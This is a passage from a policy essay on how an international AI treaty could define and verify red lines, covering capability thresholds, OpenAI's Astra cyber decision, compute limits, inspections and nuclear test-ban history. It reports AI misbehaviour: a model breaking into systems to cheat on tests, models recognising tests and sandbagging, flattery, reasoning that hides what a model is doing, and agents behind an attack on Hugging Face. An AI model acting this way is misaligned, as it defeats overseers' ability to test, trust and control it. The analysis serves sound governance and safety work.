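Developers derive a capability threshold by working backwards from a harm. The table shows the usual steps, using a hypothetical threshold for attacks on hospitals.

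| Step | Example | Where two testers could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Harm scenario | A gang with no expert hackers shuts down a group of hospitals | How much money and time the gang has |
| Required abilities | Break in, spread to other machines, disable the backups | Which of these the gang could manage alone |
| Test | 50 runs on a replica of a hospital network | Which tools the model gets, and whether anyone defends the network |
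| Cut-off | The model completes the attack in half of the runs | Why half, and not a tenth |
| Safety margin | The developer acts at 30 per cent, because scores have been rising by 20 points between tests | How fast the next model will improve |

Google calls the level in the last row an alert threshold, meant to warn it if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or change the alert threshold. It may also change the threshold after a model has reached it, if its staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. A company can reasonably raise a threshold that turns out to be too low, but a treaty could hardly let the party under inspection do so.

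The test itself leaves a lot of room for disagreement. OpenAI tries to measure everything an attacker could get out of a model, so it tests a version that rarely refuses requests and gives it the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model. A second laboratory with weaker supporting software could test the same model in good faith and find it below the threshold.

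Neither OpenAI nor Google relies on test scores alone to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". This flexibility helps staff catch a dangerous model that happens to score low, but two committees with the same scores could reach different conclusions.

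OpenAI's most numerical threshold is the Critical level for self-improvement. A model can reach it by bringing about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, if that pace lasts for several months. The fraction is clear, but people could disagree about what counts as a generation, and an outsider would need the company's records to measure the time. OpenAI also describes this as a lagging indicator, so by the time a model meets it, progress has already been accelerating for months.

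### Multiplying probability by severity

A risk threshold would limit the harm itself. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

A regulator would add up the results for all the scenarios, then compare the total, or the part of it that AI adds, with a limit.

In a made-up example, two groups a year try to release a pathogen, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a success would kill 10,000 people. The expected harm is 2 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 20 deaths a year. If an AI model triples the chance of success, the figure rises to 60, so the model adds 40 deaths a year, which exceeds a limit of 30 added deaths. If safeguards then stop three-quarters of the attackers from getting the model's help, the addition falls to 10, and the developer is allowed to release the model.

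The main objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. A second team of experts might put the original chance of success at 1 in 10,000, agree that the model triples it, and still calculate only four added deaths, well under the limit. Such attacks are too rare for anyone to settle the argument by counting them.

Breaking an attack into steps, as in Murray's method, does not remove the problem, because the steps may not be independent. When two steps each succeed a tenth of the time, the chance that both succeed is 1 per cent if they are independent, but 10 per cent if the groups that manage one step always manage the other.

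Jackson and colleagues describe two partial remedies. Assessors can place a risk in a broad band, rather than claim to know a single probability, and write down their assumptions. They can also use a Bayesian network, a diagram of how each event affects the chance of the next, and update it as test results and incidents come in. Both methods would show negotiators where two estimates differ, but neither would supply the missing data.

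Multiplying probability by deaths also gives a one-in-a-million chance of ten million deaths the same score as ten certain deaths, but few governments would regard the two as equal. A treaty could handle this by setting a much lower permitted probability for the largest disasters.

Risk estimates are probably more useful for choosing a capability threshold than for enforcing one. Google's 2025 cyber threshold depended on an estimate of "expected harm", even though it counted as a capability level. Negotiators could argue over the estimate once, agree on the test score that corresponds to it, and give inspectors only the score.

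### Did AI double the novices' success?

A precise measurement may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models, while the other could use only the internet.

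About four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main measure, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). These numbers are far too small to show a difference in either direction. The researchers also pooled the results of individual tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

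If a treaty prohibited releasing any model that doubles novices' success, the verdict on this trial would depend on who has to prove what.

| Rule | What must be true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The accuser must prove a crossing | The whole interval is above 2 | Not crossed |
| The best estimate decides | The estimate is above 2 | Not crossed |
| The developer must rule out a crossing | The whole interval is below 2 | Treated as crossed |

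If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies about a 13 per cent chance that the true uplift was above the threshold of two. Governments would disagree about whether to accept that risk for a weapon of mass destruction.

A larger trial would help, but would be expensive. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI and 13.2 per cent with it, researchers need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is about four times as many participants as in this trial. Even in this trial, the models tested were no longer the newest when the results came out.

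"Twofold uplift" also needs a fuller definition. An uplift of 1.4 on each of three independent steps would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7, so the same model could be below the threshold for a single task and above it for the whole project. The trial's main result shows no such effect, but with only nine successes in total it can't exclude one. Measured uplift also depends on the comparison group. OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021, whereas the trial's internet group could use what was online in 2025, so a trial that followed OpenAI's wording might have found a larger uplift.

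### Three successes in ten

AISI, which ran the RepliBench tests, had a similar problem of small numbers when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had to take over a simulated company network in a 32-step attack, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

The model succeeded in three out of ten attacks, or 30 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI would have needed about 80 attempts to estimate the success rate to within ten percentage points either way.

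For a red line on systems that are "able to" carry out such attacks, the result could mean several things.

| Meaning of "able to" | Was the model able? |
|---|---|
| Succeeds at least once | Yes |
| Succeeds more than half the time | Probably not, but the interval includes 50 per cent |
| Succeeds nine times out of ten | No |
| Succeeds against a network with active defenders | Not tested |

The loosest meaning makes the most sense if attackers can easily try again after failing. At a success rate of 30 per cent, an attacker with ten tries has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failed attempt alerts the defenders and ends the attack, the chance stays at 30 per cent. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test shows little about which situation is more realistic.

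Honest testers are also likely to disagree when tests are small. Suppose a model crosses the line if it succeeds in at least three of ten runs. If its true success rate is 30 per cent, each tester has a 62 per cent chance of finding a crossing, and two testers following identical instructions would reach opposite verdicts 47 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 50 per cent, they would still disagree about 10 per cent of the time. More runs would reduce disagreement for most models, but testers would still often disagree about a model whose true rate is exactly at the cut-off.

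### Eleven hours or 270

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either about 11 hours or more than 270, depending on one scoring choice, and more runs would not have settled which figure to use. A red line at 40 hours, the length that one researcher mentioned to Field and colleagues, would lie between the two.

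Testers must decide, for example, how to score a model that gets the right result by cheating. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may underrate a model that could have done the work honestly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that tempted models to cheat by breaking into the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a hard task. In 56 per cent of the tests, the model Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break in.

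A simplified calculation shows how scoring can have such a large effect. METR fits a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which it crosses 50 per cent. If a model succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 45 per cent of 16-hour tasks, the curve crosses at about 11 hours. If a more generous scoring rule raises only the 16-hour rate, to two-thirds, the odds of success are 4 to 1 at one hour and 2 to 1 at 16 hours. The odds halve each time the task becomes 16 times longer, so the curve now crosses 50 per cent at 256 hours.

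The higher estimate extends the curve far beyond the tasks that METR considers reliable, which end at about 16 hours, so basing a prohibition on it would be risky. The lower estimate is within the reliable range, but it is correct only if its scoring rule is correct. Negotiators could remove much of this disagreement by specifying the method along with the number: which tasks testers use, how many runs they make, what software they give the model and how they score cheating.

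### How OpenAI decided that Astra was critical

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber, one of the company's highest thresholds. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and extended its monitoring for dangerous actions to every use of Astra as an agent.

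At this stage OpenAI put the burden of proof on itself, as the Beijing scientists had recommended. It took precautions without waiting for proof that Astra was over the line. If it had applied the same rule to a twofold limit on uplift, the inconclusive biology trial would have triggered precautions.

OpenAI then looked for firmer evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra did much better than Sol on this version too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

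Experts also directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that, once the browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

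Astra was plainly very good at hacking, but another tester could have read the threshold differently. One version of it requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI described successes against a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. A strict tester might have said that three targets are not "many" and asked how much the experts had helped. OpenAI's verdict is more believable because the company had a commercial reason to avoid the "Critical" label, though the label may well attract some customers.

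The consequences were milder than the framework's wording suggests. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the Call's organisers quote that promise as an example of a red line that companies already apply. OpenAI did pause some frontier training for two weeks, but this was after the Hugging Face attack, to make its training systems more secure. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives both the attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls.

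On 28 August the company restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The release began on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. The threshold worked as a fairly serious checkpoint, but it did not prohibit anything OpenAI wanted to do once its safeguards were ready.

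Safeguards also raise the question of where to set a threshold. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. About one in 12 requests got past Astra's own refusals, though other filters might have caught them. OpenAI judged that all these measures together "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Under the framework, its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides and a board committee oversees the decision, with no requirement that anyone outside the company agree.

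OpenAI was also revising its rules while applying them. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, 11 days after the first warning about Astra, it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It used the existing wording for the September decision, so it did not change the threshold to suit this model. But a company that writes, interprets and revises a threshold could change it to suit a later model, so a treaty would have to give at least one of these tasks to someone else.

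By November OpenAI had tightened its procedure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which suggests that its rules can delay a release by more than a few weeks.

### A shared score for intelligence

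OpenAI has since proposed a series of capability thresholds for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it argues that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. It complains that it has been making costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory of the Global Call, makes the technical case in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

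A model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and perplexity measures how well it predicts each one. A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a lower score is better. Unlike testing hacking or biology skills, measuring perplexity requires no simulated network, human volunteers or committee to interpret the result.

Perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text, isn't yet a measure that different testers could apply alike. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal to use it but points out that developers divide text into tokens in different ways. If two models find a passage equally surprising overall, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their perplexities could be 7.4 and 12.2. Testers could correct for this by measuring surprise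 per character, but they would also need a common text that no model had seen in training. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and that outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published.

Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model dangerous. It measures what a model learns from predicting text, before the further training that teaches it to reason and use tools. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores on OpenAI's graph. A perplexity threshold would have treated them alike, even though GPT-5.2 was much more capable. Computing power has a related weakness as a stand-in for capability, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount.

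Perplexity could still help decide which models need closer testing. A treaty could require every model below a certain perplexity to undergo the slower tests for hacking and biological uplift, and set other triggers for models that improve through later training. An error at that stage would usually mean some unnecessary testing for a developer, whereas an error in a prohibition could ban a harmless model or permit a dangerous one.

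## Could other parties check that the line is being kept?

When OpenAI decided that Astra had reached its Critical level, most governments could not verify the decision because they had no access to the version the company had tested. Parties to a treaty would want to verify compliance, and what their inspectors need to see depends largely on how the red line is worded. Inspectors would have to count chips to check a limit on the computing power that goes into a model, but they would need access to the model itself if the limit were on what it can do.

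| What the line limits | What an outsider would need to see | Who holds it | What a violator could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as computing power | Where the chips are and what they are doing | Data centre owners, cloud companies, chip makers | Small data centres; training disguised as ordinary use |
| A model's abilities | The model without its safeguards, and time to test it | The developer | Skills that tests fail to bring out; models for internal use only |
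| A model's conduct in use | Logs of its actions and reports of incidents | The developer, cloud companies, customers, victims | Altered logs; copies on private computers |
| A state's own use of AI | Military or police software, and the orders for using it | The state | Nearly everything |

### Counting computing power

Computing power is the easiest of the four to put into law. Developers can estimate in advance how many arithmetic operations it will take to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The developer must then test the model for serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, but may still sell it.

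A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would ban superintelligence outright and use limits on computing power to judge whether the ban is being kept. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits on computing power for training without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing.

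| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Training with more than 10²² operations but below these limits | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, in one cluster | Only in a declared facility that inspectors can visit |

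These limits are strict, since between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need more study. They say they would rather limit what a model can do, but they chose computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

The draft's counting rule is also meant to prevent developers from making a training run look smaller by choosing a convenient number format. Chips can work with more or less precise numbers, so the rule counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

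Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, so Scher and colleagues consider it fairly safe to leave clusters this small unmonitored. By the same arithmetic, about 390 chips, costing about $12 million, could reach the limit in a month. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 such chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. A prohibited training run could therefore fit in a building that satellites might miss.

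For this reason the draft also provides for chip registers, inspections and whistleblower protection, and has inspectors track new chips from the factory onwards. Tracking new chips is easier because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. But China is building its own supply chain, and inspectors would still have to find the chips that companies have already bought.

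Inspectors who find a chip still need to know whether it is training a new model or running a finished one. They could rerun a sample of the jobs the owner has declared and compare the results. They could also require slow cables between chips, which would be fast enough to run a finished model but too slow to train one with 2025 methods.

### How a fixed limit loses its meaning

Any limit on computing power steadily weakens as AI becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to the draft's limits.

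| Years after the limit is set | Operations needed to match a model that first took 10²⁵ | Time 16 H100s need to match a model that first took them two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 10²⁴ | 730 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 243 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 81 days |
| 3 | 0.37 × 10²⁴ | 27 days |

A model that starts out ten times over the limit becomes legal, subject to approval, after about two years and a month, though it is just as dangerous. The unmonitored clusters are a bigger problem. Within three years, the owner of 16 chips could do in a month what had taken two years. Negotiators could keep cutting the limit, but to stay equivalent to the original 16 chips, it would have to fall below one chip after three years and to about a fifth of a chip after four. That is roughly the power of a high-end gaming card, so inspectors would have to search people's homes.

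Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. If negotiators review a limit every two years, a jump like that could make it out of date soon after a review.

Scher and colleagues' draft addresses this by also banning or controlling research on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview them and rely on whistleblowers. The restrictions follow from the arithmetic, but they sacrifice much of the simplicity that made computing power attractive, because inspectors would have to judge whether new mathematical ideas were too useful for AI development as well as count chips.

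The EU's computing-power threshold has become outdated in two ways. Companies have bought far more chips, so more models exceed it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months and reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. More efficient training also lets a capable model stay below it. Raising the threshold would exempt weak models that used a lot of computing power, but it would also miss more of the capable models that were trained efficiently.

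The Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary, but the official text of 27 July 2026 still set it at 10²⁵. The Commission can also place a model that falls below the threshold in the same category as those above it if its abilities or impact are equivalent. This is a sensible safeguard, but it requires the Commission to measure abilities, which the threshold was meant to avoid.

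### Models that recognise a test

Even inspectors with full access to a model may get misleading results. Casper and Mindermann report that some advanced models can now recognise tests and change their behaviour in response. Apollo Research found this so often in a Claude 4.6 model that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, or behaves as its makers intend. Researchers also worry about sandbagging, in which a model does worse than it could on a test of dangerous skills. It is unclear how well future models will recognise carefully designed tests.

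Models that recognise tests could badly weaken a definition that rests on test results. Under the draft line on self-replication, a system passes if it makes no unauthorised copy of itself in 200 jobs. Suppose a model would make such a copy in 2 per cent of the jobs it believes to be real. If it never recognises a test, its chance of passing is about 2 per cent. If it recognises nine tests out of ten and makes no copies in those, it might copy itself in only the other 20 jobs, and its chance of passing rises to 67 per cent.

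A failed test is still good evidence, because a model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can. A pass becomes weaker evidence, and it was never conclusive. Casper and Mindermann note, for example, that in April 2025 OpenAI's tests did not reveal how readily GPT-4o would flatter users, including by affirming unhealthy behaviour.

Drafters can allow for this by treating a failed test as proof of a violation, but a pass only as permission to release the model for a limited time. Any later incident could overturn the pass. Testers could also hide their tests among ordinary tasks, or make small changes to the model's internal workings to bring out abilities it doesn't otherwise show. Those changes require much deeper access than a customer gets.

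### Checking conduct

A red line on conduct is in some ways easier to check, because a model's actions can leave traces outside the developer's premises. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July 2026 attack before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. A foreign inspector could have learned of it from Hugging Face but would have needed OpenAI's logs to learn who was behind it.

The company under suspicion holds most of those logs. Participants in the Athens session suggested that cloud providers should also keep logs of large AI workloads, according to The Future Society. A second set of records would make it harder for a developer to alter its own, unless the developer owns the data centre. The participants also suggested that developers make tamper-proof commitments before release, recording what a model can do and how they have restricted it. A developer could do this by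 publishing a digital fingerprint of the statement, which would no longer match if a word were changed. A match would show that the statement predates the release, without proving it true.

A model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence than a record of its actions. Casper and Mindermann describe models that chose an answer because of a hint they should have ignored, then gave a logical argument for it. Training models to produce reasoning that looks acceptable may also teach them to hide what they are doing. A definition that depends only on recorded actions, like the one in *The Missing Boundary*, avoids this problem.

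Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the largest gap in verification. Their users don't have to keep logs, and Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are only three to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A red line on their conduct would have to rely mainly on victims' reports or on preventing the release of dangerous models.

The EU now has some of the powers that a treaty inspector would need. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The attack on Hugging Face came shortly before these powers took effect, and an association of small technology companies described Europe's response as silence (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act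 Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Later that month the Commission asked companies about their safety and security measures. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. A regulator with a large market can evidently get replies from companies on several continents. But the replies are the companies' own accounts, and the Commission has not published the companies' names, so other governments cannot judge how thorough the review is.

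### What a state can keep to itself

States would find it easiest to hide their own use of AI, because the party under inspection controls the software, the building and the guards. Software is also harder to inspect than a missile, because a country could let inspectors examine its nuclear command system one day and install a different version the next. Negotiators in talks on autonomous weapons have had the same difficulty with verifying human control.

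Some uses of AI by states are more visible. People can see cameras in a street, and companies that sell surveillance software may advertise it. An outsider could often confirm that a police force uses face recognition, but it would be harder to prove that officers use it to track members of one ethnic group.

Athens participants expected governments and companies to invoke national security and to claim that superficial human oversight was enough to comply. Scher and colleagues try to accommodate military secrecy by using more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors at sensitive data centres. They acknowledge that other parties may consider this unfair. The arrangement also creates an incentive to move forbidden work to a military site.

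### Testing without giving away secrets

Companies have their own reasons to keep inspectors out. A model's weights may be worth billions of dollars, and anyone who copies them has the model. Under the superintelligence draft, both American and Chinese inspectors would have to review the code and data for every monitored training run on site and approve the run in writing, so either country could block the other's work. The inspectors could not take data away, but they could remember good ideas they had seen.

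Researchers are developing less intrusive methods. Casper and Mindermann describe a double-blind test, in which the tester cannot see the model's weights and the developer does not know which tests the tester runs. This protects the developer's property and stops the developer from training the model to pass. It would also keep the tests secret, which matters because a good test of weapons knowledge has to contain some of that knowledge. Casper and Mindermann say that such secure methods are possible, but companies have put few of them into practice. Someone still has to build efficient systems and decide how much access each test requires. Rival states would also have to agree on a computer they both trust to run the tests.

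Special features in AI chips could reduce the need for visits. A chip could produce a signed statement of who is using it, where and how much, without revealing the model or the user's data. An inspector in Geneva might then confirm that a data centre in Texas had spent the week running an old model. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it would take another two to five years to develop versions that could withstand tampering by a capable state. Until then, they would rely on inspectors or have the chips switched off.

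Casper and Mindermann argue that even competitors can gain from sharing some safety work, as Boeing and Airbus do. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators and for an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. Without a waiver, competitors who agree to delay their products could look like a cartel. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what Amodei wanted had been law in the EU since August 2025.

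Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). This is progress, but companies can stop inviting them. A treaty would have to give evaluators a right to stay and a duty to report to someone outside the company.

### Is an unchecked promise worth anything?

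Scher and colleagues consider verification essential to an agreement because they expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Each would then fear losing to a cheating rival if it stopped work, so neither would stop. On this view, a red line that nobody can check is worthless, and may be harmful if it makes people think the problem is solved.

Unverified rules can still change what people do. A government that signs a prohibition has to explain it to its officers and contractors, some of whom may refuse to break it or may leak the evidence if others do. It also becomes harder to ask a parliament to fund something the country has promised not to build. Companies provide some evidence for this, since OpenAI paused some work and tightened its security even though no outsider could make it apply its Critical threshold to Astra.

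But Casper and Mindermann note that some AI companies have revised their safety frameworks after crossing earlier risk thresholds, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

An unchecked promise is probably more reliable when a party has less to gain by secretly breaking it. A state gains little from secretly letting software launch its nuclear weapons, and its own generals have good reason to fear a malfunction, so a promise not to allow this could hold without inspections. But a state that secretly built a superintelligence might expect a lasting advantage over all its rivals, so a promise alone would be a weak restraint.

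Imperfect verification can still deter violations. Suppose a violation is worth $1 billion to a company if nobody notices, and costs it $4 billion in fines and lost sales if someone does. The company should expect to lose money by cheating once the chance of detection exceeds 20 per cent. This reasoning fails if the violator expects to become too powerful to punish, or if a single violation could be irreversible. Those cases need inspections that can stop the work before it is finished.

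Where inspections are impossible, precise wording matters even more, because employees and journalists have to do the checking. An engineer who sees a model copy itself to an unlisted computer knows what to report if the treaty bans exactly that. If the treaty only forbids a system from increasing its power "unduly", the engineer has to decide whether the copying counts before risking a career to report it.

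## How did earlier treaty talks settle their definitions?

Scientists and diplomats worked together on limits to nuclear tests in talks that ran, with long breaks, from 1958 to 1996. Those talks are the closest precedent for the dialogue that the Global Call's organisers want, because so much depended on what an outsider could detect. Negotiators on chemical weapons, biological weapons, climate change and human cloning had other difficulties and got very different results.

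### Nuclear tests and the five-kiloton limit

In the late 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on nuclear tests but disagreed about how to police it. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to study the problem before politicians negotiated. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first objected that a test ban was a political matter, but agreed to technical talks in May 1958. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviets considered these talks a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

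The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scientists from eight countries attended, but Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes it as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The American delegates were three physicists, and the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers. The Soviet team included a senior diplomat.

The experts soon agreed on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea. Underground tests were harder, because an explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. A monitoring network has to pick up the tremor and then work out what caused it. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons in 1957. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.)

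| Proposal | Size of network | Claimed performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 posts | Existing earthquake stations would be enough |
| American study | About 650 stations | Identifies 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more |
| British | 160 to 170 posts on land | Identifies 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more |

The experts chose a version of the British plan and recommended 170 to 180 posts, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. The five-kiloton limit was therefore largely a compromise over the size of the network, and nobody had shown that a four-kiloton test was harmless.

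The experts could not agree on when inspectors should visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The West wanted an inspection after every unidentified event. The Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. This mattered because even the full network would fail to identify a tenth of the events equivalent to five kilotons. The Soviets expected about 20 such cases a year and the Americans about 100.

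### The data that upset the agreement

The scientists' agreement lasted less than five months. In January 1959 American negotiators presented results from underground tests in Nevada the previous October. The results suggested that the planned network could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more.

Physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then found a possible way to cheat. They calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. A 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, might look like a one-kiloton test. A panel appointed by the White House thought a tenfold reduction was more likely.

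Soviet and American scientists argued over the new findings in Geneva in November and December 1959. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how they split along national lines over instruments, theories and data. The Soviets dismissed the American measurements because the instruments did not meet the 1958 specification, and the head of the American delegation replied that no existing instrument met it.

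The Soviets and Americans also disagreed over how to convert an explosion's energy, in kilotons, into seismic magnitude, the scale used for earthquakes. The Soviets left out readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where the waves are weak, while the Americans used every reading. The two sides fitted different formulas.

| Explosion | American formula: 3.65 + log Y | Soviet formula: 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
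|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 |

The formulas nearly agree on large explosions and differ most on small ones, which were the hardest to police. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton test, while the Soviets' final figure was 3,000. Monitoring a ban looked almost impossible with the American figure but manageable with the Soviet one.

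Barth finds no sign in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had instructions to stress disagreement. Hans Bethe, an American physicist who favoured a test ban, defended the cavity theory alongside one of its inventors, who opposed a ban. The data were so limited that honest people could interpret them in the way that suited their governments. The same could easily happen with AI tests, where a small sample or a choice about scoring can also determine the result.

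The pessimists were badly wrong about some of the science. In 1959 an American seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales put the true number at about zero. They also say that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even without the planned network. They could do so partly because the dispute had led the American government to increase its funding for seismology more than thirtyfold.

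### One number, two limits

In 1960, American and Soviet diplomats nearly agreed on a numerical limit for underground nuclear tests. In February, the United States proposed banning all those above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. The Soviets accepted the figure in March, on condition that both sides also suspended smaller tests.

Neither side knew that the same magnitude would correspond to different explosive yields in different places. Hard rock carries seismic waves better than soft rock, and some regions weaken the waves more than others. Magnitude 4.75 later turned out to mean about 10 kilotons at the American test site in Nevada but only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A treaty with the same wording for both countries would have been four times as strict for the Soviet Union.

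The talks then stalled over inspections. In letters after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy asked for eight to ten a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered two or three. In July 1963 the three powers left underground tests out and concluded the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days. It bans tests in the air, in space and under water, and does not provide for inspections. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

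In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismologists could detect much smaller explosions by then, so the figure reflected what the two governments would accept. Barth says the limit restricted testing only marginally.

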